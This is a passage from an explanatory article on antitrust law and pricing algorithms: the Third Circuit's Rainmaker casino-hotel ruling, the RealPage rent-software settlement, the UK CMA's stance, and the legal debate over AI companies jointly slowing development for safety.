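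The Third Circuit found the executive's remark even more significant than the high room prices, but the prices were also hard to explain. Casino hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, so each hotel had a strong reason to cut its prices when occupancy fell. Instead, room revenue rose about 22% between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell 8%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

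There are other possible explanations, though they may not explain everything. One of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened in 2018. If the totals include it, its new rooms would have added revenue and could have lowered average occupancy. But average room prices also rose at the hotels that were already open. Gambling also fell from about 72% of the casinos' revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019, according to state reports cited in the ruling, so filling rooms with gamblers may have become less worthwhile. However, higher room prices would themselves have lowered gambling's share.

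Neither court made findings about what Rainmaker does, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers only whether they make an agreement plausible. The Third Circuit said that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works, and that the guests would face a higher burden later. The rulings also conflict less than they first appear to. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that the Atlantic City ruling was the first by an appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege about a hub-and-spoke scheme based on an algorithm.

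The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same formulas in a spreadsheet would also be breaking the law. The court answered that the stations would not be pooling private data or relying on each other to follow the result. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies. Under that test, if a man called Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

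The Bob test works for shared software but not for separate programs that learn to charge high prices, because those programs have no common intermediary. The ruling therefore does little to close the gap between tacit collusion and agreement. It mainly makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach discovery, where they can examine the software.

### The RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department's case against RealPage also centred on private data. Gardner and Londoño report that the company's rent-pricing software used information such as its customers' vacancy rates and profit margins. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the landlords had agreed to anything. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates suggest that users of the same program priced as if they were maximising their joint profit, but the estimates would not have shown whether there was an agreement.

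Under the settlement, RealPage may base current recommendations on public data and on the landlord's own records. It may use other non-public data only if they are at least a year old, and its models may not use them to work out local patterns. The software can still help landlords with forecasting, but it can no longer recommend raising rents because the building across the street has just filled up.

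The age limit would not stop patient landlords from colluding if it only delayed the discovery of rent cuts. In the whole-number game with monthly prices, a 12-month delay raises the critical discount factor from 0.59 to about 0.96. A seller's discount factor is below that only if it discounts the future at more than about 70% a year. Landlords can also see many of their rivals' rents in public listings long before a year has passed. The settlement probably does more good by preventing the software from using one landlord's current data to set another's rent.

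The settlement also leaves some causes of high prices untouched. Programs that use only public rents and their own records could still make the same learning errors or settle into following each other. The settlement binds only the parties that signed it, and Gardner and Londoño point out that a later administration could object to conduct that this one accepted. They still expect other software companies to treat it as a guide. They also argue that the RealPage and Rainmaker cases show existing law is adequate. That may be right for shared private data, but neither case tested the law on programs that learn separately.

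### The British approach

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly said in a March 2026 statement that competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information indirectly, for example through a company that supplies their pricing algorithm. A business may be at fault if it could reasonably expect a recommended price to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. The supplier can also be liable.

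Ordinary cartels that use software are the easiest cases. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Businesses that break the rules risk fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover. The authority offers leniency to firms that report having shared sensitive information through an algorithm, and pays informants up to £250,000.

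Competition law is harder to apply to algorithms that coordinate without contact between the firms. Like Section 1, the main British ban applies only if firms acted together, which under the British ban means through an agreement or a "concerted practice". But the authority can also open a market investigation, which examines how a whole market works. The authority says this may allow it to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding, or whether any such understanding was tacit.

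This power works better for dealing with learning programs than a test based on agreement does, because investigators can start with the harm to buyers. They would still have to estimate what competitive prices would have been and find a remedy that lowers prices in that market.

### Slowing AI development together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development together for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea. Supporters argue that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, and that the public would be safer if they all slowed down. Critics say this would be a cartel that limits output and leaves customers with worse products.

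*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies on 18 September. The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking for regulation. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman said work on safety need not wait for an exemption.

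FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulations, which he said would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

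Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption from competition law, but many wanted official guidance. Sharing safety tests would be easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because it need not delay any product. If courts cannot weigh safety against lost competition, even an agreement to slow down that prevented a disaster could be illegal. That is a reason for lawmakers to decide whether to allow such agreements, though an exemption could also protect companies that use safety as an excuse to collude.
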